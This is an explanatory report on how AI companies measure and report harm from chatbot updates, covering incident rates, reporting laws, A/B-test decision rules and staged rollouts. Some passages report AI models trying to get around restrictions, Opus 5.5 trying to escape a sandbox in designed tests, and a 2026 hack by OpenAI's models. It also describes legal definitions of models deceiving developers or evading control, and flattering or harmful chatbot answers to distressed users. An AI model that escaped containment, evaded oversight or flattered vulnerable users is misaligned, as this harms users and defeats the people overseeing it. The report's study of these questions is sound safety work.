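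Even counting bad answers involves judgment. Clinicians who graded the model's answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change materially as it refined its methods, and that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. If it reports 0.05 percent next time, readers will need to know whether the detector changed before they can treat that figure as an improvement.

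### Google's rate for AI Overviews

Google defended AI Overviews by saying it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. That rate can't be ranked against OpenAI's 0.01 percent of messages, or one in 10,000, because OpenAI was counting signs of distress in people and Google was counting faults in its own output.

Google's choice to count unique queries can greatly affect the rate it reports. Suppose people make 70 million searches using 7 million different queries, and one of those queries produces a dangerous summary. The rate is one in 7 million unique queries whether one person searched for it or 100,000 people did. If 100,000 did, one search in 700 showed the dangerous summary. Counting unique queries does keep a stunt query that thousands of people copy from dominating the figure, which may be a fair reason to use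 it. A company that reported both rates would show what share of searches were affected as well as what share of unique queries.

The numerator is also narrow, because Google defines a violation as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies. A summary could be false without being a violation. Google gave no figure for accuracy and said only that AI Overviews were on par with featured snippets, an older feature that shows extracts from web pages, in its tests. The rate also covers only the violations that Google found, and Google didn't say in its post how many summaries staff checked or how they chose them.

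Google begins its post by reporting that people were more satisfied with their search results, asked longer questions and were more likely to stay on the pages they clicked. The company could cite these figures along with its violation rate to argue for keeping the feature, though longer visits do not show that the summaries were true.

### Harm that nobody searches for, and totals that mix tests with real use

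A count of zero incidents is informative only if the company was looking for them. When OpenAI tested its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so having no such incidents on record would not have shown that the update was safe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into strange conversations after he received emails about them in March. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar".

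OpenAI had some warning as early as 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She worried about people relying on Replika, a companion app that used the model. Krueger later said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company can use old warnings like hers to decide what its detectors should look for before it has any incidents to count.

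Journalists later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count is a minimum because it includes only the cases reporters could find. The number of people ChatGPT seriously harmed could be far from both this figure and OpenAI's 560,000.

The opposite problem arose in September 2026, when a large incident count was published without a denominator. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken problematic steps, such as trying to get around their restrictions. Some happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests where staff tried to make the models misbehave. The count included failed attempts, and most of the incidents were not known to have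 caused harm outside the companies.

A company that runs twice as many tests of this kind will find roughly twice as many incidents, even if the model is the same. Mills's sources said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small percentage can produce a large count. Anthropic reported that in one type of test, its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, in 1.5 percent of runs. The company had designed these tests so that the model could not complete its task without escaping. The rate is useful for comparing Opus 5.5 with another model on the same test, but not for predicting how often customers will see such behavior, since few of them will give the model a task like that.

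The total is still worrying because some incidents affected outside organizations and users' data, and Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had been slower than the company wanted. With this many cases, a company has to find the few serious ones quickly, and a single total doesn't help it do that. Separate counts for tests and real use, each split into attempts, successes and actual harm, would be more useful. It would then be sensible to divide the real-use incidents by the number of agent tasks customers had run, because agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can do damage without anyone typing a message.

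### What companies must report to governments

Companies must report some incidents to governments, but the laws in California and New York were written for disasters. The table shows the rules for the most capable general-purpose models as of December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; following the code is voluntary |
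| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same computing threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

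AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the California law, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, when either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

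If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law has the same 24-hour rule and nearly the same definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). The law also allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

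Most harms that a chatbot update is likely to cause fall below these thresholds, including delusions, emotional dependence, bad medical advice and false statements about a person. Even a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify, because the model would have given bad answers, not escaped anyone's control. A thousand separate breakdowns would not count as a catastrophe under the law either, since they would not arise from a single incident of the listed kinds.

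Some serious agent incidents fall outside the California law too. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered this gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the incident.

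The EU's threshold is lower, because serious harm to one person's health can be enough to require a report. A suicide linked to a chatbot could be reportable in the EU but not in California, though the company would first have to judge whether the model had contributed to it. Milder dependence or a general rise in flattery would probably not be reportable in either place. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days of becoming aware of it (ALLAI, 2025). BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

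Signatories to the code must also look for incidents by monitoring news reports, research and incident databases, and must give users and outsiders clear ways to report them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). After first reporting an incident, signatories must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that doesn't sign can show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

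A separate EU duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category based on what a system is used for. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations will apply to many of these systems from 2 December 2027, and to those covered by certain product laws from 2 August 2028.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In California, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state will instead publish anonymized, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York's office must start producing similar reports in 2028.

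## Writing the decision rule before the test begins

A company with usage figures, ratings and incident rates has to decide how much of a gain on one measure justifies a loss on another. If it decides after seeing the results, people who want to launch can usually find an interpretation that supports launching. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) warns that teams who wait for the results before defining a regression will explain away every regression they see.

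*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) includes a simulation in which a new feature had no effect on any of three metrics and the test allowed five looks at the data. Testing one metric, chosen in advance, once at the end led to a launch about 4.5 percent of the time. Stopping at the first look that seemed significant raised that rate to as much as 14.2 percent, and reporting whichever metric looked best at the end raised it to as much as 14.4 percent.

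A decision rule states, before the test begins, which results will lead the company to widen the release, hold it or roll it back. Companies can combine usage data and incident reports in three main ways: a weighted score, a main measure with guardrail metrics, or a veto.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A chatbot company gives an update to 200,000 randomly chosen users and compares them with 200,000 users of the old version. In the old group, 50 percent of users return each day, compared with 50.6 percent in the new group, a gain of 1,200 people that is very unlikely to be chance. An automated detector flags signs of serious distress in 140 users of the old version (0.070 percent) and 168 users of the new one (0.084 percent). The difference is 0.014 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.003 to +0.031. Across 100 million users, that interval would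 run from about 3,000 fewer flagged users to 31,000 more.

### A weighted score

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, define an overall evaluation criterion as a quantitative measure of an experiment's objective. It can be a single metric or a weighted sum of several. The chatbot company might use this one, with both changes in percentage points, and launch if the score is above zero:

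score = change in daily return − *w* × change in flagged distress

The weight *w* is the number of returning users the company would give up to avoid one more flagged user. If *w* is 10, the score is 0.6 − 0.14 = +0.46, and the company launches. If *w* is 100, the score is 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8, and it does not. The decision changes at a weight of about 43 (1,200 divided by 28). No statistical method can show whether one more person in distress matters more than 43 people opening an app. Many people would say it matters far more, but a product team could defend a lower weight by arguing that many flagged users are in no danger.

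Even with equal weights, the sign of the score can depend on the units. In percentage points, daily return rose by 0.6 and distress by 0.014, so the score is 0.586. In relative terms, daily return rose by 1.2 percent and distress by 20 percent, so the score is −18.8. A team that chose the units after the test could get either result.

The argument for using a score is that the company has to decide how much weight to give harm, and a large benefit can then outweigh a trivial harm. People also have to settle their differences early. Kohavi (2008) told an audience that the one point to remember from his talk was to agree early on what they were optimizing. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), who work on Spotify's testing system, object that a good score takes long research and that experimenters may struggle to understand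 a complicated one.

A score can also rise when a change harms users, if it contains the wrong measures. Kohavi's talk suggested time on site and visit frequency as possible measures, and a chatbot can raise both by making people dependent. Kohavi and colleagues later described a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked more useful by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should aim for more sessions per user and fewer queries per task.

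Harm that develops slowly is harder to include in the decision rule. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, recommend a criterion that a company can measure in a short period, such as one or two weeks. A breakdown that takes two months to develop would not show up in that period, so it would not affect the decision, whatever weight the company gave it in the rule.

### A main measure with guardrails

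Guardrails limit how much damage a company will accept elsewhere in exchange for an improvement. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, report that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. Page load time is a guardrail on Bing and the news site MSN. Teams expect a new feature to slow the page slightly, but generally do not allow a large slowdown.

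Spotify has published its full rule. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, its system recommends a launch only if:

1. at least one success metric has improved significantly;
2. every guardrail metric has passed a non-inferiority test;
3. no metric has become significantly worse;
4. no check on the experiment itself has failed, such as a check that the two groups are the expected sizes.

A non-inferiority test begins by assuming that the new version worsens the guardrail by the full margin or more, and passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. For the chatbot company, the first two conditions amount to this:

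launch only if the lower limit for daily return > 0 and the upper limit for distress < margin

The interval for daily return runs from about +0.29 to +0.91 points, so the update meets the first condition. If the company had set a margin of 0.007 points, a tenth of the old distress rate, the update would fail because the upper limit for distress, 0.031 points, exceeds it.

Spotify's third condition protects against margins that are too generous. In a very large test, a guardrail metric can worsen by a statistically significant amount and still be within its margin. If the margin were 0.05 points and the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.02, the non-inferiority test would pass an update that had almost certainly increased distress.

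Airbnb sends doubtful cases to people for review. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three checks. The first compares the estimated damage with a threshold. The second requires the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate) to be below a fraction of that threshold, such as 0.8. The third checks for any significant worsening in especially sensitive metrics. With a threshold of 0.007 points, the chatbot update would pass only the third check, because its estimated damage is 0.014 points and its standard error is about 0.0088, above the limit of 0.0056. The test would need about 490,000 users per group to bring the standard error below that limit.

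Airbnb can also set a higher threshold for a test that covers fewer users, so that small tests take about as long as large ones. That may be reasonable for page load time, but it would be a mistake for distress, because the tolerable rise depends on what happens after launch, when everyone has the update.

A team can game a guardrail by choosing a wide margin or a measure that the update is unlikely to move. A ratio such as the share of distressed messages can fall just because users send more messages, so Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator alongside any ratio. To stop teams from picking convenient guardrails, Microsoft advises computing a core set of metrics for every experiment in a product, and Spotify's platform automatically enforces company-wide guardrails.

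Small increases in harm can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the distress rate by just under 0.007 percentage points would nearly double it, from 0.070 to almost 0.140 percent, without any of them exceeding the margin. A company could catch this by comparing each update with a version from a year ago as well as with the last one, or by setting a yearly limit on the total rise.

Guardrails can also limit safety changes that reduce usage. Facebook weakened a change that demoted harmful posts after finding that people were opening the app less often.

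### Who has to prove what

Many companies use a weaker guardrail, which blocks an update only if the measure has become significantly worse. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg explains that this weaker guardrail allows a launch when there is no evidence of harm, whereas the stronger one requires evidence that any harm is within a set tolerance. The chatbot update passes the weaker test because its interval for distress includes zero, but it fails the stronger one on the same data.

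The weaker rule gives a team that wants to launch a reason to run a small test. If the update raises distress by a fifth, a test with 20,000 users per group has about a 7 percent chance of finding a significant rise. With 200,000 per group, the chance is still only about 36 percent. A non-inferiority rule reverses the incentive, because the team has to test enough people to rule out a serious rise.

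It also matters how strong the evidence must be. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were the same, and companies commonly call a result significant below 0.05. With 140 flagged users in the old group, the new one would need 175 to reach that level. App Developer Magazine's *Top Five Lessons from Running A-B Tests* explains LinkedIn's reasoning for stricter thresholds: if 0.05 suits an effect that the company thought 50 percent likely beforehand, 0.001 suits one it thought about 2 percent likely. The stricter threshold is a good way to avoid being misled by a surprisingly good result. But if the company applied it to a harm that nobody expected, the new group would need 201 flagged users, 44 percent more than the old one, before the harm counted.

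The burden of proof can override a weighted score. With a weight of 100 on distress, the score in the example is −0.8, but its interval runs from about −2.5 to +0.9. Because the interval includes zero, a company that blocked only significantly negative scores would launch the update, despite having chosen a weight that strongly favors caution. Requiring proof of harm before acting can therefore undo most of the benefit of carefully choosing which harms to measure and how much weight to give them.

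The weaker rule may be good enough when the stakes are low. In 2012, a Bing employee's idea for longer advertisement headlines raised revenue by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period, so a large hidden harm was unlikely, and a slightly worse search page would not injure anyone. Schultzberg also thinks new teams should start with the weaker test, because it is easier to use and far better than no guardrails. He reports that almost all teams at Spotify move to non-inferiority tests within a year.

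### Vetoes, and evidence without a number

Some harms are too rare for any of these tests. If nobody among 200,000 users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 15 per million, or 1,500 people out of 100 million. For harms as serious as a death, a company can use a veto instead:

launch only if confirmed new faults on the list = 0 and open objections = 0

In the example, clinicians might read all 308 flagged users' conversations without knowing which version each person used. Suppose they find three conversations in which the new version encouraged someone to stop taking prescribed medication, and none in which the old version did. If both versions were equally likely to do this, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three cases came from the new version, so the difference would not be statistically significant. Under the veto, three confirmed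 cases are enough to hold the update while engineers look for the cause.

The rule has to refer to new faults because the old version will also have some terrible conversations if enough people use it. A company that blocked every update after one bad answer would keep the old version and its faults forever. Engineers can check whether a fault is new by giving both versions the same conversation many times.

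Testers' objections are harder to handle, since "it feels slightly off" has no rate or interval. Rating the concern 3 out of 10 for use in a weighted score would be false precision, and the company would still have to invent a weight for it. It is more useful to let an objection shift the burden of proof. Once the tester has described the behavior and given examples, the update waits until someone has checked whether the concern is real. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals is similar.

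If a tester thinks an update flatters people, the company can check quickly by having ten colleagues each compare answers from the two versions without knowing which is which. If eight of them find the new version more flattering, the result is suggestive, because eight or more would pick it only about 5 percent of the time if they were all guessing. The company should collect objections before anyone sees the A/B results, when testers have less reason to doubt themselves.

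Managers can defeat a veto by defining the listed harms narrowly, leaving skeptical testers out of the review or pressuring them to withdraw. Testers can misuse a veto by blocking changes simply because they dislike them. A written reason, a deadline for the check and a record of how earlier objections turned out would limit both problems. Someone other than the manager who wants to launch should decide when an objection has been answered.

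Schultzberg and colleagues write that decision makers always use some information from outside the test, and they advise putting as much of it as possible into the rule. They have also seen teams leave out guardrail measures that would need too many users. If those teams still consider these measures informally, they take the same risk without knowing how large it is.

### How clinical trials handle the same conflict

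Drug trials often have clear evidence of benefit from many patients and uncertain evidence of harm from a few. Schultzberg and colleagues compare success metrics to a trial's efficacy endpoints and guardrails to its safety endpoints. But unlike an ordinary A/B test, a large trial also has rules about who sees the data while it is running.

In a clinical trial, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the interim results for each treatment group at planned intervals and recommends whether to continue. The researchers and the sponsor usually do not see those results. In a technology company, the people who built a feature often watch its results from the first day. Kohavi and colleagues describe people who saw a promising trend in the first few days and concluded that users were starting to like the feature, although chance often produces such a trend.

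These committees generally need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. One common rule allows an early stop for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001. The threshold for harm is often looser, and a committee can recommend stopping before the data reach that threshold. The standards differ because continuing too long with a harmful drug injures the people in the trial, while stopping too early for benefit may put a useless drug on the market with little known about its side effects.

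The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known example of treatments improving a measure that doctors could see quickly while worsening the outcome that mattered. Doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to prevent deaths. In 1989 the trial stopped two of the drugs early because more patients died on them than on a placebo.

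Suppose the chatbot company required a p-value below 0.001 to accept a benefit, but paused an update if the one-sided p-value for an increase in distress was below 0.10. Daily return easily meets the standard for benefit. The one-sided p-value for distress is about 0.055, so the company would pause the update and investigate. This rule would also pause about one in ten harmless updates if the company checked the data once, and more if it checked repeatedly.

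The case for caution is in one way stronger for a chatbot than for a drug. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and doctors check on them. People in an A/B test may not know they have a new version, and usually nobody contacts them afterward to ask how they are.

### When strict margins block good updates

Strict margins can block most harmless updates. Even if the chatbot update had no effect on distress, it would fail the 0.007-point margin about 87 percent of the time with 200,000 users per group. If the old group had 140 flagged users, the new group would need 122 or fewer for the update to pass. Adding guardrails makes a harmless update even less likely to pass. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if it has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is less than 11 percent.

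Delaying an update can also harm users. If OpenAI's estimate for its October 2025 update is right, each week without it left more people with bad answers in difficult mental health conversations. DoorDash, the delivery company, argues more generally that experiments need speed, and that standardization is a better way to reduce false positives than conservative rules of thumb. LinkedIn's SQR framework also balances speed against quality and risk, and *SQR* (2018) describes an algorithm that uses this balance to recommend the next step in a rollout.

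A large company can solve much of the problem by testing more people. With about 2.2 million users per group, a harmless update would have an 80 percent chance of passing the distress margin. Two groups of that size make up less than 0.6 percent of the users of a product with 800 million weekly users. With ten guardrails and a success metric, Spotify's method would require each test to have about a 98 percent chance of passing to keep the overall chance at 80 percent, which roughly doubles the number of users needed. Rydberg says that using data from before the experiment can cut the required sample by about half, though this probably works less well for a person's first crisis, which past behavior may not predict.

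A bigger test also exposes more people to any harm the update causes. If the rise of 0.014 percentage points is real, giving the update to 2.2 million users would result in about 310 more of them being flagged. A company that already suspects harm should therefore read the flagged conversations and try both versions on a fixed set of difficult prompts before it enlarges the test.

It also helps to hold and review an update that fails a margin instead of rejecting it automatically. Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped only about five of them after review. InfoQ does not report how many of the other 20 later caused problems, so these figures don't show whether the reviewers were right. For updates designed to reduce a known harm, a company can make that harm the main measure and accept wider margins on less important measures, such as satisfaction.

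Most experiments also fail for reasons unrelated to strict margins. *Introduction and Motivation* reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and InfoQ (2025) gives a win rate of about 12 percent for Spotify. Rydberg, in an article promoting Spotify's testing software, reports that the company rolls back 42 percent of experiments. Rydberg attributes these rollbacks to guardrails but also seems to count changes that failed to improve their target. Spotify still runs a large testing program despite stopping many experiments. The comparison with AI models is imperfect, because a music app can discard a new button with little loss, while a model update may contain months of work and dozens of improvements that engineers cannot easily separate.

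A company can estimate the effects of a margin by applying it to past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared several launch rules on 123 past A/B tests, estimating how much each would have improved its main long-term measure. Netflix then adopted a new decision metric and has since computed it for 257 tests. Those tests were about engagement, but a chatbot company could do the same with harm, counting the good updates each margin would have delayed and the bad ones it would have stopped. It would need reliable incident records for the updates it launched, and it would have to estimate the effects that the blocked updates would have had.

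## Planning a staged rollout so that harm has time to show

A company can apply a decision rule only to the evidence it has at the time. In the last example, 200,000 people per group were too few to rule out a serious rise in distress, and some harm takes longer to develop than a test lasts. A rollout plan therefore has to set both how many people get the new version at each stage and how long the company waits before the next stage.

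### The order of the stages

*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft releases updates to its Office apps to successive groups of users, called rings. Developers and employee volunteers, a few hundred people at most, try an update for up to a week. A larger group of employees then uses it for up to another week. Next, tens or hundreds of thousands of outside users who have signed up for early features use it for two to four weeks before it goes to ordinary users. In the employee rings, an update passes if no serious bug worsens a guardrail metric by more than about 10 percent. In the ring of outside volunteers, it passes only if it has no negative effect on the guardrail metrics.

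Microsoft runs an A/B test inside each ring. Without one, a team would have to compare this week's figures with last week's, which Xia and colleagues say reliably detects only changes of 10 percent or more. They examined hundreds of Office rollouts from 2018. In the employee rings, 35 percent of rollouts significantly moved a guardrail metric, and 79 percent of those did so within three days. In the outside rings, about 30 percent moved one, mostly by amounts too small to detect among a few hundred employees.

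The table shows how an invented company might adapt this for a chatbot with 800 million weekly users. In stages 3 and 4, the company compares the new version's users with an equal number of randomly chosen users who keep the old one.

| Stage | Who gets the new version | Minimum wait | What the stage can reveal | Who approves the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 employees | 1 week | Crashes and expert testers' objections | Product manager |
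| 2 | 100,000 volunteers | 1 week | Common new faults | Product manager and head of safety |
| 3 | 800,000 random users (0.1%) | 2 weeks | A rise of one fifth in signs of distress | Head of safety |
| 4 | 24 million random users (3%) | 8 weeks | A doubling of a one-in-a-million harm | Chief executive, on the head of safety's written advice |
| 5 | Everyone except 8 million random users (1%) | 6 months | Harm that develops slowly | Head of safety |

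At Microsoft, the people who own a feature generally decide when to move it to the next ring of users, though they can have the system stop a rollout automatically if it badly damages a key metric. This works well for crashes, but owners may want to defend a popular change in a chatbot's tone, so in this plan the product manager cannot approve the later stages. The plan should also say what happens if nobody approves the next stage. The safe default is to keep the release at its current stage.

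Microsoft measures the wait between rollout stages for its online services in busy periods, such as workdays, because a quiet weekend hardly tests an update. For a chatbot, the wait should cover the time a harm takes to develop plus the time a report takes to arrive. If dependence on the chatbot takes three weeks to become serious and complaints take two weeks to reach the right team, a company deciding in week four will have no evidence of it.

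Twelve weeks is a long time to hold back a good update. A company could reasonably skip stages when it only corrects a typo in the system prompt, and keep the full plan for changes to personality, memory or training rewards. An update that fixes a known danger may also need to be released faster.

### Choosing who gets the new version next

Choosing users at random gives the fairest comparison, because those who get the new version differ from the rest only by chance. It also exposes every kind of user to the new version at once, including people in crisis and people looking for ways to misuse it. A random 0.1 percent of 800 million users would include about 560 of the 560,000 people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

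Starting with trusted users limits misuse, but these users may not resemble the people who come later. Xia and colleagues describe a test in which Word for Android opened documents in a view designed for small screens. Most of the early users who sent feedback said they liked it. In the usage data, however, engagement rose only among the roughly 30 percent of users who created or edited documents, and fell among those who just read them. Microsoft redesigned the feature. Volunteers for an early chatbot release are probably more technically confident than average, and may be less likely to mistake the chatbot for a conscious friend.

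A company might expand a rollout region by region because laws, languages or the availability of support staff differ between countries. These differences can make comparisons between countries misleading. If a company launches a model in Canada in December and uses Australia as the comparison, a rise in distress among Canadian users might come from the winter rather than the model. Randomly assigning users within Canada to the new or old model avoids this problem, but the company would still learn little about how the new model responds to suicidal people who write in Hindi.

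Widening by capability means giving many people the new model while withholding its most dangerous abilities, or trying new safeguards on a weaker model first. The company can then test ordinary uses at scale while keeping the worst outcomes unlikely, but it learns little about what people would do with the abilities it withheld.

### How many people each stage needs

A company can work out the size of a stage from the smallest change it wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the share of users affected under the old version and *p*₂ is the share it wants to be able to detect under the new one, the number needed in each group is approximately:

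*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change (the test's power) at the 5 percent significance level. It is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for that significance level and that power.

| Change to detect | Users needed in each group | Users affected, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Daily return rises from 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 | 78,500 and 79,300 |
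| Signs of distress rise from 0.070% to 0.084% | 616,000 | 431 and 517 |
| A one-in-a-million harm doubles | 23.5 million | 24 and 47 |

A test designed around daily return is therefore far too small to measure the harms. With 157,000 people per group, the company would have almost no chance of detecting a doubling of the rare harm, since it would probably see no cases in either group. The company should make each stage large enough to detect the rarest harm it wants to catch, even though the usage results will be clear much sooner.

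These numbers also hold only if the company finds every case of a rare harm. If it learns of only one case in ten, it needs ten times as many people, or about 235 million per group. Few companies have that many users, so most have to search conversations themselves instead of waiting for reports.

A company that has seen no cases of a harm can use the "rule of three" to estimate how common the harm could still be. If the harm affects each user with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is about e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably compatible with zero cases is about 3/*n*. After no cases among 100,000 users, the true rate could be as high as 3 per 100,000, or 24,000 people among 800 million. If the company hears of only one case in ten, that figure rises to 240,000. To rule out a rate above one in a million,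 the company would need three million users without a case, and confidence that it would have heard of any case that occurred.

### Looking at the results every day

Staff will want to check results during a rollout, since nobody should wait two weeks to stop an obviously harmful release. But repeated looks cause more false alarms, as in the earlier simulation with five looks. Even when two versions are identical, the measured difference between them fluctuates as data arrive, and each look adds a chance of finding it past the significance threshold.

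*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial in which the data were checked 100 times. When there was no real effect, the usual 5 percent test produced a false positive 37.6 percent of the time. False alarms matter even when they only pause a rollout, because engineers who spend days searching for faults that do not exist will learn to ignore the alerts. Microsoft runs tens of thousands of A/B tests a year, and 10,000 harmless tests would set off about 500 false alarms even if each test checked one metric once.

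Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen limit. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values for A/B tests that remain valid whenever the user stops the test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a version that Netflix uses when it gives new software to a small random group. One faulty release stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The test took about 65 seconds to detect another release that made videos slower to start. Netflix's previous tests would have needed at least 30 minutes. In 100 simulated comparisons of identical versions, with a look after every new pair of observations, two standard tests raised 57 and 64 false alarms and the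 sequential test raised none.

Netflix's method has two other features that would suit a chatbot. It compares the whole distribution of results instead of the average, because a release can make a few viewers wait much longer without changing the average waiting time. A chatbot company could compare hours of use this way to detect an update that keeps a few people talking all night. The test can also end with a pass once any difference is clearly smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen, similar to a non-inferiority margin.

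Rare harms will take longer to detect than playback faults. A playback fault affects many viewers at once, whereas a chatbot company may receive only a few serious reports a week. Lindon and colleagues warn that their method for counting events assumes the events arrive at a steady rate, which is doubtful in a long test. They suggest comparing each group's share of the events instead, and Lindon and Malek develop such tests in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*.

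In a simple test, the company gives the old and new versions to equal numbers of people and starts with a score of 1. Each confirmed incident on the new version multiplies the score by 4/3, and each one on the old version multiplies it by 2/3. If the versions are equally harmful, each incident is equally likely to come from either, so the score stays at 1 on average. It then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The company can therefore check the score after every incident and pause the rollout if it reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

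The score reaches 20 after 11 incidents in a row on the new version, while a one-sided test performed only once would need five. If the new version doubles the harm, the score reaches 20 after about 55 incidents on average. In stage 4 of the invented plan, a one-in-a-million harm that doubled would produce about 72 incidents across both groups in eight weeks. The alarm would therefore typically come in the sixth or seventh week, provided the company found every case.

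A company that doesn't want to monitor continuously can schedule a few checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Microsoft's Office teams get results after 3, 7 and 14 days, and Microsoft advises teams to set automatic alerts on guardrail metrics. Whichever method a company uses, the veto on confirmed new faults should still apply.

### Harm that takes months

Adding users to a test can reveal rarer harms, but not harms that take longer than the test to appear. If an update causes breakdowns only after six weeks of use, a four-week test will find no difference between users with the update and users without it, whether it includes a thousand people or 400 million.

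Microsoft's reasons for short tests do not apply to dependence. Xia and colleagues found that extending one employee test from 7 to 14 days added only about 20 percent more users and lowered the smallest change in crashes they could detect from 10 percent to about 8 percent, so they judged the extra week not worth the delay. That is sensible for crashes, because a program either crashes or does not, but the second week matters for dependence because the same people have used the product for longer.

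The long-term holdout described earlier solves the timing problem. In the invented plan, 8 million people stay on the old version for six months after stage 4. Comparing them with everyone else could reveal a rise of about 4 percent in signs of distress. Most companies will release several more updates in that time, so if distress rises, the holdout will show that something in those six months caused it, but not which update. A new, smaller holdout for each major update would help separate their effects.

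A company can also use the delayed surveys described earlier to check on people from an early stage months later. This works best if the comparison group still has the old version. If everyone else got the update four weeks after the first group, the survey can measure only the effect of the extra four weeks, which may be small even if the update has harmed both groups. The company also needs to record who had which version and get permission to contact people about their health.

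A slower rollout limits how many people are exposed to a harm before it appears, though it cannot make the harm appear sooner. Suppose an update seriously harms one in 10,000 users, and nobody notices until the eighth week. If all 800 million users have had the update since the first week, 80,000 people will be harmed, compared with 2,400 if the company has kept it to 24 million users. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o reached its users in two days, which left no time for a harm of this kind to show. But if an update is good, waiting means that 776 million people go without it for two months.

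### Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos models

In 2026, Anthropic staged its releases both by user, starting with trusted ones, and by capability. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, would go only to selected organizations. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations received it to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said that before it could release models this capable generally, it would need safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

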